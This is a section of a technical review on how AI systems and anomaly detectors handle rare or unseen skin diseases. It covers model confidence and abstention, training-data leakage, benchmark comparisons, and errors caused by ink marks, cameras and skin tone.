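ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also each missed the diagnosis in at least one difficult case of childhood rash, as Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026) report in *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*. None of these three studies covers rare skin diseases separately, and newer flagship models may do better, so it remains unclear how well the strongest current models recognise rare skin diseases.

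### Confidence and abstention

Some patients will have diseases a model wasn't trained on, regardless of how many it was trained on, so it also needs to indicate when a diagnosis is uncertain. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini to make diagnoses from photographs taken by patients and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On 78 cases, Gemini's first diagnosis matched the consensus of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist.

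The confidence ratings were much less useful. On a larger set of 318 cases, the average rating for a model's first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2, with little variation between cases. The correlation between the models' ratings and the dermatologists' confidence was only 0.05 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases would miss many that dermatologists find difficult.

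At least one dermatologist had listed the same condition for 67% of the diagnoses that Gemini rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, and for 47% of those that GPT-4o-mini rated 5. Agreement rose with confidence, so the ratings contain some information, but all three models were overconfident.

Wang and colleagues tried a more extreme test by covering the lesion in 200 photographs. MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, typically basal cell carcinoma. When prompted to describe the visible features before deciding, it abstained on 72% instead of 12%. That is a large improvement from rewording a prompt, but the model still diagnosed 56 photographs with no visible lesion. The experiment did not test whether the model can notice that a visible lesion is an unfamiliar disease, which should be harder than noticing that a lesion is hidden.

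The commercial models in Bhagwat and colleagues' study never declined to answer in 5,248 attempts. The prompt asked for three diagnoses without offering the option to abstain, so this result shows their default behaviour, not whether they can abstain.

### Published cases in the training data

Many test images are public, so they may also have been in a model's training data. To build DermLIP's training set, Yan and colleagues searched 566,571 open-access medical articles for skin images and their captions. DermCase draws on similar openly licensed articles. SkinGPT-X's rare-disease images came from sources such as ResearchGate, Healthline and Wiley's online journals. Chen and colleagues excluded diseases that overlapped with their main training data, but that does not rule out overlap with the data used to train Qwen3-VL or the original PanDerm.

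This blurs the meaning of "unseen". The training data might include:

- other photographs of the disease without a diagnosis,
- other photographs with the diagnosis in the caption, or
- the test photograph itself with its published diagnosis.

If a model's training data included the test images, a correct answer may come from memorisation. The PanDerm paper notes that an earlier model, SwAVDerm, was trained on web images that included pictures from DermNet and ISIC, both common sources of test images. PanDerm's designers relied mainly on private collections to reduce this risk.

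Leakage of test cases into a model's training data normally raises its score, so it is unlikely to explain poor results such as MedGemma-27B's 26.1% on DermCase. It does make good results hard to trust, and it might partly explain why models did better on DermNet than on the hospital photographs, although the hospital cases were also more severe. Private photographs taken after a model's training ended, with biopsy results, would give a more reliable test.

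### Outlier detection with PanDerm's features

A foundation model can also supply the features for an anomaly detector, which can flag a lesion without naming the disease. PanDerm's system for screening whole-body photographs includes such a detector as an "ugly duckling" check. Like Mohseni and colleagues' detector, it measures each lesion's distance from the patient's average lesion. But it uses PanDerm's features and flags outliers with the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the distances.

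In the usual version of this rule, the threshold is 1.5 times that range above the top of the middle half. If the middle half of a patient's distances ran from 4 to 6, the range would be 2, and the program would flag any lesion with a distance above 9.

The full system also uses a classifier that predicts which lesions need a closer look and another that uses measurements, such as those from a 3D body scanner. It flags a lesion if any of the three checks is positive. It caught 89% of the malignant lesions and found cancer in 79 of 80 affected patients. It recommended 3,498 lesions for closer examination, while the staff who had photographed the patients selected 8,913.

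These results combine all three checks, so they do not show how much the outlier check contributed. The outlier check is also not fully unsupervised, because the team first fine-tuned PanDerm on lesions labelled as high or low risk. It flags lesions that are unusual for one patient, rather than diseases missing from the training data. To test detection of missing diseases, researchers could keep Merkel cell carcinomas out of both pretraining and fine-tuning, then check whether their features lie unusually far from those of familiar diseases.

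## Comparing detectors on public benchmarks

Teams that build anomaly detectors usually choose their own test images, so the detector with the higher published AUROC may not be the better one. Cai and colleagues designed *MedIAnomaly* to allow direct comparison. They ran thirty methods on seven medical image datasets, using the same training and test images for every method and, where possible, the same network. They trained most methods three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

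They rejected some popular collections as too easy. In one set of gut images, the normal pictures had a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal ones had a black thumbnail or none. A detector could separate the two groups by that corner alone.

### Results on the ISIC 2018 skin images

For the skin test, every detector trained on the 6,705 nevi in the official ISIC 2018 training data. It then scored 909 nevi and 603 images of the six other diagnoses from the official test data. The table shows a selection of the results:

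| Method | What the anomaly score measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AnatPaste, two-stage | How rare the image's features are among nevi | 0.807 |
| ReContrast | Error in reconstructing features | 0.792 |
| Autoencoder comparing small windows | Error in brightness, contrast and structure | 0.770 |
| Large ImageNet network, not adapted to skin | How poorly the image's features fit those of nevi | 0.762 |
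| Plain autoencoder | Pixel error | 0.745 |
| Variational autoencoder | Pixel error | 0.745 |
| f-AnoGAN | Pixel error and discriminator error | 0.739 |
| Diffusion model with Gaussian noise | Pixel error after noising and denoising | 0.731 |
| Small ImageNet network, not adapted to skin | How poorly the image's features fit those of nevi | 0.717 |
| GANomaly | Difference between the latent variables of the image and its copy | 0.634 |
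| Raw pixel intensity | Brightness | 0.512 |

The autoencoders received images of 64 by 64 pixels, AnatPaste and the ImageNet networks 224 by 224, and the diffusion model 256 by 256. An original HAM10000 image has about 270,000 pixels, so the autoencoders' inputs had about 1.5% as many. Yet doubling the width and height left the plain autoencoder's AUROC at 0.744, or 0.750 with proportionally more latent variables. Cai and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders make little use of fine detail, which is worrying for dermoscopy, where small dots and pigment lines can matter.

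Results on other organs are a poor guide to results on skin. AnatPaste beat the plain autoencoder on one chest X-ray collection (0.884 to 0.675) but lost to it on retinal photographs of glaucoma (0.718 to 0.790).

### How ReContrast works

ReContrast reconstructs an image's features instead of its pixels. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ReContrast*, started from an earlier method called reverse distillation. It uses an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of everyday photographs, to turn each image into grids of features. A decoder then learns to rebuild those features from a compressed version. If a is the encoder's feature list at one position in the image and b is the decoder's, the error there is the cosine distance:

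distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine distance between a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the distance is 1. Because the decoder was trained only on nevi, the distances should be larger for other lesions.

An encoder trained on everyday photographs may ignore details that matter in skin, so it makes sense to train the encoder on nevi too. But the encoder can then lower the training error by producing uniform features that are easy for a decoder to rebuild. When Guo and colleagues tried this, the training error fell almost to zero while the features lost much of their variety.

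ReContrast treats the encoder's feature list as a fixed target when comparing it with the decoder's, so training cannot simply move the encoder's list towards the decoder's output. It also keeps a second, frozen copy of the encoder. The decoder must rebuild the frozen encoder's features from those of the trained encoder, and the trained encoder's features from those of the frozen one, which makes plain copying harder. Training also concentrates on the normal areas that the decoder still rebuilds badly, such as edges, to reduce false alarms.

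In the *MedIAnomaly* skin test, ReContrast scored 0.792 and reverse distillation scored 0.683. ReContrast's changes therefore seem to help, although reverse distillation's score varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 0.052).

### How AnatPaste works

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomy-aware Self-supervised Learning for Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs*, designed AnatPaste to find lung disease. It creates artificial anomalies and learns from them:

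1. Find the lungs in a normal X-ray, using a brightness threshold.
2. Copy a random patch of the X-ray and paste it elsewhere, through a mask that has blurred edges and covers only lung.
3. Train a network to distinguish altered X-rays from the originals.
4. Discard the network's final layers and measure how common a new image's features are among the normal training images.

If m is the mask's value at a pixel, the new pixel's value is (1 − m) × original + m × patch. For example, with an original value of 0.8, a patch value of 0.3 and a mask value of 0.6, the result is 0.5. The gradual blend matters because a network can recognise a sharp seam without learning anything about disease. CutPaste, an older method that pastes patches without a lung mask, scored 0.733 on the skin images.

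The fourth step also helps. When Cai and colleagues used the network's own answer to "altered or original?" as the anomaly score, the AUROC on skin was 0.772 instead of 0.807. A network that often fails to classify real lesions as altered can still have learned features that separate them from nevi.

Surprisingly, a method designed for lungs ranked first on skin. Its brightness threshold might happen to outline the mole or the skin around it, making the pasted patches resemble irregular pigment, but Cai and colleagues did not test this. An obvious next experiment would be to try a mask designed for moles.

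### How much does generative training add?

The control methods in the table show how well a detector can perform without learning to produce images of nevi. Brightness alone gives an AUROC of 0.512, barely above chance, so differences in brightness alone do not explain the plain autoencoder's 0.745.

The ImageNet networks are a much harder control to beat. They had learned to classify everyday photographs and were never retrained on skin. Cai and colleagues only fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of the training nevi, then scored new images by how far they departed from it. The larger network reached 0.762, ahead of the plain autoencoder, the VAE, f-AnoGAN, the diffusion model and GANomaly. The best image-reconstruction method, the autoencoder that compares small windows, scored only 0.008 higher.

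On this test, learning to reconstruct or generate nevi gave almost no improvement over a ready-made network. The two clear improvements came from ReContrast and AnatPaste, neither of which generates whole images. The autoencoder is smaller, though, with 2.35 million parameters compared with 58 million for the larger ImageNet network, and it beat the smaller ImageNet network, which has 11 million.

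Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. With 909 nevi and 603 other lesions, random variation in which images were selected for testing could by itself shift an AUROC by about 0.025 in either direction. Comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise, but the data do not firmly establish that the larger ImageNet network is better than the autoencoder, or that AnatPaste is better than ReContrast.

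### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

In their own paper, Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.902 for ReContrast on "ISIC 2018", far above the 0.792 in *MedIAnomaly*. Both teams trained on the same 6,705 nevi. But Guo and colleagues tested on the challenge's 193 validation images, not its 1,512 test images:

| Method | AUROC on 193 validation images | AUROC on 1,512 test images |
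|---|---|---|
| ReContrast | 0.902 | 0.792 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.851 | 0.683 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.798 | 0.739 |
| GANomaly | 0.725 | 0.634 |

All four methods did better on the smaller set, probably because its images are easier, although differences in software and settings may also have contributed. The ranking also changed, with reverse distillation ahead of f-AnoGAN on one set and behind it on the other. ReContrast scored lower than AnatPaste on the same images, so comparing its 0.902 with AnatPaste's 0.807 from a different set would wrongly suggest that ReContrast was much better.

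#### Normal sets and test mixtures

The normal set can matter more than the method, as with adGAN's AUROC of 0.98 for separating lesions from bare skin.

The mix of diseases in the test also affects the score. Lu and Xu's overall AUROC would have been about 0.82 instead of 0.779 if their test had used the full dataset's disease proportions.

Some measures, such as average precision, also depend on the share of abnormal images. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are abnormal, averaged over many thresholds. AnatPaste scored 0.681 on the skin test, where guessing would give about 0.40 because 40% of the images are abnormal. In a clinic where 2% of lesions were abnormal, guessing would give 0.02, and AnatPaste's score would also fall steeply.

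#### Several photographs of one lesion

Many lesions in public datasets appear in more than one photograph, so splitting the data by image can put the same lesion in both the training and test sets. Ma, Han and Liu (2026) avoided this in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* by keeping all images of a lesion in the same set.

*Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik, 2026) split the ISIC 2019 training data by image because some images had no lesion identifier. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over eight diagnoses, was 0.993 on the paper's own test split and 0.934 on the official test images. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 76%. Part of the drop may come from images of the same lesion appearing in both the training and test splits, but the official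 images may also be harder to classify.

#### Choosing the best version of a model

A network changes throughout training, so researchers must choose which saved version to use. Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026) point out in *AUCp* that many supposedly unsupervised studies use labelled examples of disease to make this choice. Cai and colleagues used no validation set but acknowledge that researchers still rely on test results to find the best number of latent variables.

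Siddiquee and colleagues propose a way to choose without labels. Their program treats every training image as normal and every unlabelled test image as abnormal, then picks the version with the highest AUROC on these partly wrong labels. The errors do less damage than one might expect. If new nevi look like the training nevi, the detector can separate the two groups only by guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. For a version that separates the 603 abnormal images from nevi with an AUROC of 0.80, the result is

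(603 × 0.80 + 909 × 0.50) ÷ 1,512 = 0.62

A version with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.58, so the program would still pick the better version. The method can fail if a network memorises its training images, because every new nevus then looks abnormal. Siddiquee and colleagues argue that a large, representative training set prevents this.

They tested the idea on the same ISIC 2018 images as *MedIAnomaly*. CutPaste, Foreign Patch Interpolation (FPI) and Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA) all learn from patches pasted into normal images:

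| Method | AUROC at the end of training | AUROC of the chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | 0.544 | 0.681 |
| NSA | 0.644 | 0.711 |
| FPI | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.730 | 0.749 |
| AnatPaste | 0.818 | 0.820 |

Depending on the version chosen, FPI scored either well below the autoencoder or level with it. AnatPaste's score hardly changed and was close to the 0.807 in *MedIAnomaly*, which makes its first place more credible. NSA's results are less reassuring because it scored 0.735 in *MedIAnomaly* but 0.644 here at the end of training, with the same training and test images.

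A clinic could use its own unlabelled photographs in the same way, but the method would help little with a rare disease. If one photograph in 1,000 showed the disease, improving the AUROC for that disease from 0.70 to 0.80 would raise the combined figure by only 0.0001.

### Is a nevus-against-the-rest test a test of unseen disease?

The six diseases in the ISIC 2018 test are unseen only in the sense that the detectors trained on nevi alone. Ordinary skin classifiers already cover all six, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The test does have enough images to give fairly precise results, which is hard to achieve with rare cancers.

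Classifiers trained on those diagnoses separate them from nevi much better. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on eight diagnoses, using dermoscopic images, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's location. Its AUROC for separating nevi from the seven other diagnoses was 0.964 on about 3,900 validation images from ISIC 2019. A version trained only on images from Barcelona reached 0.918 on 1,835 validation images.

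These figures come from different images than the *MedIAnomaly* test set, and they may be somewhat high because the team used the validation images to decide when to stop training. The classifier also had patient information that the anomaly detectors lacked. Even so, 0.92 to 0.96 is far above AnatPaste's 0.807. A clinic looking for melanomas among moles would do better to train a classifier on labelled melanomas.

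An anomaly detector would be more useful for diseases that the classifier does not cover, but the nevus test is weak evidence of how well it would detect them. Lu and Xu's AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across the six diseases, so the average is a poor guide to performance on a seventh. A detector working alongside a classifier would also need to treat every disease the classifier covers as familiar, and Li and colleagues' VAE did barely better than chance in a test of that kind.

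The AUROC on this test also rewards a high score for a harmless keratosis just as much as one for a melanoma.

Many of the methods are also mismatched to the task. Guo and colleagues built ReContrast mainly to find local defects, such as a scratch on a product or a lesion in an otherwise healthy eye. A melanoma differs from a nevus as a whole, so for skin they average the error over the image instead of taking the highest error. Cai and colleagues make the same distinction and describe the six diagnoses as relatively far from the normal set. A rare cancer that looks much like a familiar lesion would be a harder test.

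### Studies that leave out the unknown class

The ISIC 2019 challenge comes closer to the real problem, because 2,047 of its 8,238 official test images belong to an unknown class with no training examples. Ma and colleagues kept these images in one of their tests and had their classifier label images "unknown" when its highest class probability was below 0.6.

Other researchers still remove the unknown class. In a November 2026 study, Alptekin and colleagues excluded it, leaving 6,191 images, because they had designed their system for the eight known diagnoses. Their best balanced accuracy was 0.650, compared with 0.636 for the challenge winner. They conclude that their system performs at least as well, but warn that the two tests differ.

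The 2019 winner's 0.636 is an average over nine classes, including the unknown class, where its success rate was close to zero. Its average over the other eight must therefore have been about 9 × 0.636 ÷ 8, or roughly 0.71, so it did better than the newer system on the diagnoses that both tried to recognise. The newer system looked like an improvement because its test left out the unknown class, which also removed the only images that could show how it handles an unfamiliar disease.

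### What a better public test would contain

A more useful test would treat all the common diagnoses as familiar and measure detection of specific diseases outside that list, such as Merkel cell carcinoma. The cancers would need biopsy results, and each disease would need its own score, because good detection of harmless rashes could otherwise hide poor detection of tumours. Each disease would also need more than a handful of cases, since even about 100 images would leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.05 in its AUROC.

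The familiar and unseen lesions should come from the same clinics and cameras. If the moles came from a Vienna hospital and the Merkel cell carcinomas from journal articles, a detector could separate them by lighting or image quality, just as it could use the thumbnails in the gut images. The organisers would also need to supply different rare diseases for tuning than for testing, keep the test labels private and limit how often teams can check their scores. They should include ordinary clinical photographs alongside dermoscopic ones.

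Two collections from 2026 supply parts of such a test. DermCase covers a wide range of diseases, but most of them have only one case. The SkinGPT-X collection has enough images of Merkel cell carcinoma to score detectors meaningfully on that disease, but those images were already public, and the collection has no ordinary moles photographed under the same conditions. The ISIC 2019 unknown class is available now and has plenty of images, but few of them could test whether a detector catches a rare cancer.

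## Testing for errors from ink, cameras and skin tone

Factors unrelated to disease, such as a ruler beside a mole, a few hairs or a new camera, can make a harmless lesion look unfamiliar and raise its anomaly score. A detector can also give an ordinary score to an image with an obvious oddity. An AUROC can hide both errors, because the familiar and unfamiliar images in a test usually differ in several ways at once.

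To find what causes a flag, testers change one feature of an image and keep the rest the same. For example, they might score a photograph of a nevus, then digitally add an ink mark to a copy and score the copy. The AUROC for separating marked copies from originals should be near 0.5 if the detector is meant to flag only disease, and near 1.0 if it is meant to flag images on which a classifier may be unreliable.

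| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ink, ruler or hair | Add it, remove it or recolour it | The lesion, the skin and the camera |
| Camera | Photograph the lesion again with a second device | The patient and the lesion |
| Skin tone | Compare patients with lighter and darker skin | The disease, the camera and the clinic |

Skin tone is the hardest to test, since nobody can photograph the same mole on another person's skin.

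### Ink and colour charts

Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions, using 25,266 ISIC images without rulers, ink or colour charts (coloured patches photographed beside the lesion). They tested whether 40 detection methods would flag images with ink or a colour chart. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the ink or chart. A few dozen of these images showed industrial products, and the rest came from ISIC.

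The team measured how closely each colour resembled a lesion by the distance between average red, green and blue values. The average lesion was (176, 116, 77) and the average red chart (222, 52, 57), so the distance was

√(46² + 64² + 20²) ≈ 81

The distance for black charts was 124. The team called colours "similar" if the distance was below 90, which included red, orange and yellow charts but not green, blue, black or grey ones. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, as yellow scored 86 and grey-white 100.

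Most methods were worse at detecting marks that looked less like a lesion, the opposite of what one might expect. Feature-based methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance, had an average AUROC 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. The drop was 1.5 points for confidence-based methods, which rely on the classifier's output or its last layer of features. The team named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

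Red charts might differ from black ones in size or position as well as colour, so the researchers also recoloured the charts. They turned the lesion-coloured charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion, leaving texture unchanged. The table gives AUROCs for three methods:

| Method | Lesion-coloured charts | The same charts turned black | Other charts | The same charts turned lesion-coloured |
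|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.913 | 0.859 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Diffusion model with pixel error | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.751 |

With the Mahalanobis distance, turning charts black made them harder to detect and giving them a lesion's colour made them easier, so colour affects detection. The nearest-neighbour results are less clear, because turning charts black lowered the AUROC by 0.054 but giving them a lesion's colour also lowered it.

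The diffusion model, which adds noise to each photograph and then removes it, was the only method that showed no drop in any of the three ISIC comparisons. This may be because it compares pixels instead of using the classifier's features, although Anthony and colleagues did not test this. A version that compared the images through another pretrained network still showed a drop. The pixel-based version was much worse than the Mahalanobis distance at detecting charts, but better at detecting green, purple and black ink (0.709 against 0.636).

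In a separate experiment, the team changed which features the classifier had learned to use. They trained some models on ordinary chest X-rays, in which the heart is bright, and others on copies with the heart reduced to a third of its brightness. They then added small squares to the test images. The models trained on ordinary X-rays detected bright squares better than dark ones, and the other models did the reverse. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the classifier's task, because the squares were the same in both cases.

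The evidence on ink is weaker. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, but only 22 images had red ink alone. With so few images, sampling error could move an AUROC by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The paper's narrow confidence intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of images. The team also used the test results to pick the best settings for each kind of mark, and at some layers of the network red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

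Purple and black ink, which are harder for detectors to flag, account for 98% of the ISIC images with a single ink colour. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black, so if a detector misses the ink, the classifier may misdiagnose the lesion.

None of the ISIC tests involved an unseen disease. A tumour might be harder to detect if its colour differs from that of the lesions in the training data, but it also differs in shape and texture. The tumour is also the part of the image that the classifier analyses, whereas an ink mark lies beside it.

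### Why a strange colour can score as ordinary

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot among the training images. Suppose one feature follows colour, with a standard deviation of 5, and another follows fine texture, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If black ink moves an image by 5 along the colour feature, it adds a distance of 1. If red ink moves an image by only 1 along the texture feature, it adds a distance of 2, so the red ink gets the higher score even though it changed the features less.

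Anthony and colleagues checked whether real networks work this way. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features of training images vary, then measured how well each direction separated similar-coloured from dissimilar-coloured marks. High-variance directions tended to separate them better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.47), so variance probably explains only part of the effect.

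Their remedy removes the directions most sensitive to colour. If F is an image's feature list and the columns of U are the five most colour-sensitive directions, the new feature list is

F⊥ = F − UUᵀF

The detector then scores F⊥. For a feature list of (5, 1) and a single colour direction of (1, 0), F⊥ is (0, 1). The team found the directions using colour charts and tested the remedy on ink, so the remedy did not depend on having seen the test marks. It narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar colours for several feature-based methods, though not all, and added almost no computing time.

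In skin screening, a detector that ignores colour might miss a red-purple Merkel cell carcinoma or a pink melanoma, because colour is one of the clues that distinguish them from ordinary moles. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images was less reliable. Strong changes narrowed the nearest-neighbour method's gap between red and other ink from about 16 points to 10, but widened another method's gap from 6 to 10. They also cut the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

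Confidence-based methods are less sensitive to colour, but they can miss unfamiliar marks. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found that such a mark can *raise* a classifier's confidence, for example if something similar happened to appear with one diagnosis in the training data. Feature-based methods were usually better at detecting the marks but worse at identifying which of the classifier's answers were wrong. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of method together.

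Testing one factor at a time also works only for factors that somebody has thought of. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes an experiment with two artificial marks, one known to the testers and one hidden. Checking the known mark revealed a gap in performance but missed a much larger gap caused by the hidden one. A program that grouped similar images without labels found the larger gap. A clinic could group its false alarms the same way and look at what the images in each group have in common.

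### A generative detector on another scanner's images

A new camera can affect every pixel, which is a particular problem for detectors that add up reconstruction errors. Suppose a camera shifts all 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 color image by 0.1, and the decoder does not reproduce the shift. The summed squared error rises by about 490. An abnormal patch that covers 5% of the image, with an error of 0.3 per value, adds only about 220. A harmless mole photographed with the new camera would then score higher than a suspicious one photographed with the old camera.

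Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, found this problem in brain scans. They trained a VAE on MRI scans of 653 healthy people and tested it on a tumour dataset made with different scanners and settings. Image slices *without* a tumour from the second dataset received higher reconstruction errors than healthy slices from the first, with an AUROC of 0.84. For slices with tumours the figure was 0.92, so much of the signal came from the change of dataset. (The tumour-free slices came from patients with brain tumours, so some may have been subtly abnormal.)

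The VAE also detected the disease less well on the new scans. It separated slices with tumours from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.83 for artificial lesions added to scans from the original dataset. The two tests used different lesions as well as different scanners, so the scanners may not account for the whole difference. Matching the brightness distribution of the new scans to the training data, a common correction, raised the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.74.

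Heer and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by looking at where the errors were. A lesion should produce large errors in one place, while a new scanner should produce small errors everywhere. If r is each pixel's share of the total error and n is the number of pixels, the spread is

H = −sum of r × log(r) ÷ log(n)

With four pixels, H is 0 if one pixel has all the error and 1 if all four have equal shares. H reached an AUROC of only 0.65 for finding tumours, worse than the plain reconstruction error. H may work even less well on close-ups of skin, because a mole can fill much of the frame and spread the error widely even if the camera hasn't changed.

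### Two audits with smartphone photographs

Researchers can train a classifier to ignore camera differences so that it copes better with new cameras. The network learns separate features for the lesion and its surroundings, and training penalizes lesion features that reveal which dataset an image came from. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined how this "disentangling" affects anomaly scores.

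The networks learned from ISIC images and from unlabelled smartphone photographs in PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection. Tran tested whether scores based on the lesion features could separate the two datasets. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.40, worse than guessing, because the phone photographs lay closer to the familiar disease clusters than the ISIC test images did. Seven other scores, including nearest-neighbour distance and the energy score, averaged between 0.39 and 0.45.

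The features still contained information about which dataset each image came from. A simple classifier trained on them, using dataset labels, separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81. An anomaly detector has no such labels, so it cannot learn which small differences matter.

This result is partly expected because the training deliberately made these two datasets hard to tell apart. Distance-based scores averaged 0.828 for an ordinary network without this training. However, that network also had 2,048 features instead of 16, and Tran tested only one copy of it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disentangling. If a team trains a classifier to ignore a camera, a detector built on the same features cannot be relied on to flag that camera's images. It is not known whether the detector would also miss more unseen diseases.

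Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, kept the smartphone photographs out of training. They trained a classifier on 11,259 images from the HAM10000 and Derm7pt collections to distinguish melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis. Its macro-F1, a score averaged over the four diagnoses that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.3% on new images from those collections to 54.9% on 1,376 phone photographs. On average, it misclassified 43% of the melanomas in the phone photographs as nevi.

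The phone photographs differed from the training collections in their mix of diseases as well as in the camera used. Nevi made up 70% of the training collections but 18% of the phone photographs, most of which showed basal cell carcinoma. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 52 images of each diagnosis from each source. The gap shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 14.8, so the mix of diseases explains roughly a quarter of it. The rest could come from the cameras, the patients or other differences between the collections.

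The classifier could also pass uncertain cases to a specialist, using thresholds set on the original collections. On familiar sources it decided 32% of cases itself and was right on 98% of them. On the phone photographs it decided 11.5% and was right on 93%. Referring more cases is a fairly safe way to fail, but it would leave specialists with nearly nine in ten of the phone cases.

The same audit tested unseen diseases, with discouraging results. The researchers took 362 images from Diverse Dermatology Images, a Stanford collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, all showing conditions outside the classifier's four:

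| Score | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.502 | 97.2% |
| Entropy | 0.515 | 96.9% |
| Energy | 0.599 | 96.9% |

Random scores would give an FPR of 95%. The scores barely changed even though the clinic, the patients and the diseases were all different, and any of these differences might have made the images easier to flag. Shakir and colleagues tested only one trained copy of the classifier and did not try a generative detector or the Mahalanobis distance, so other methods might do better on the same images.

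### How few images show dark skin

Dermatologists often describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which is based on how skin reacts to the sun and runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (black). *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a method for making skin classifiers fairer, reports that HAM10000 is heavily skewed towards types I to III. The dataset has no skin-type labels, so an exact count is not available. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that ISIC 2020 also lacks these labels.

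Researchers have tried to fill the gap by estimating skin tone from the images, as in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019). The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan( (L − 50) ÷ b )

L is the skin's lightness from 0 to 100, and b is its position between blue and yellow. Skin with an L of 70 and a b of 15 has an angle of 53°, which counts as light. If a shadow lowers L to 40, the angle drops to −34°, which counts as dark.

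*CAMEO* ran into this problem on HAM10000. The images that the program had labelled "dark" showed shadows, hair and pigmented lesions instead of dark-skinned patients, so *CAMEO* abandoned the labels. This casts some doubt on other work that relies on automatic labels. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022), for example, used a variation of the method to label ISIC images and then trained classifiers to disregard skin tone, with some improvement on new datasets.

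Having too few dark-skinned patients in the normal set could cause both false alarms and missed melanomas. The detector may give an ordinary mole a high score because the dark skin around it differs from most of the skin in the normal set. A detector that reacts to contrast could also give a melanoma a low score, because a dark lesion contrasts less with dark skin.

### Detection results by skin type

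The most direct evidence comes from Roy and colleagues, who split the results of their rare-disease detector by Fitzpatrick type. They knew the skin type for 1,543 of the 2,129 test cases. The table compares their best ensemble with a simpler one that put all rare diseases in a single reject class:

| Skin type | Familiar cases | Rare-disease cases | AUROC, simpler ensemble | AUROC, best ensemble |
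|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 209 | 127 | 0.751 | 0.829 |
| III | 364 | 249 | 0.782 | 0.843 |
| IV | 333 | 215 | 0.771 | 0.848 |
| V and VI | 28 | 18 | 0.773 | 0.943 |

These results show no sign that detection is worse on darker skin, and the best ensemble did especially well on types V and VI. But that group has only 46 cases, or 3% of those with a known skin type. Sampling error alone could move its score of 0.943 by about 0.08 in either direction, and Roy and colleagues warn against firm conclusions. The result for type IV is more dependable. These results come from a detector that used ordinary photographs and was trained on labelled rare diseases, so they may not apply to a generative model trained on dermoscopic images of nevi.

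No published study appears to have measured how false alarms from a generative skin-lesion detector vary with skin tone. The closest work on unsupervised detectors concerns photographs of faces. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) links unequal treatment of different groups to properties of the data, but leaves remedies to later research. The 2026 audits did not measure the effect of skin tone either. Shakir and colleagues compared results by age and sex but had no usable skin-tone labels.

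Studies of classifiers suggest that adding more images of dark skin may not be enough to remove bias. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) found that classifiers could still be biased by skin tone when the training set had balanced numbers from each Fitzpatrick group. Training a separate model for each group improved the AUROC for every group. A clinic could also train separate anomaly detectors if it had enough normal images of every skin type.

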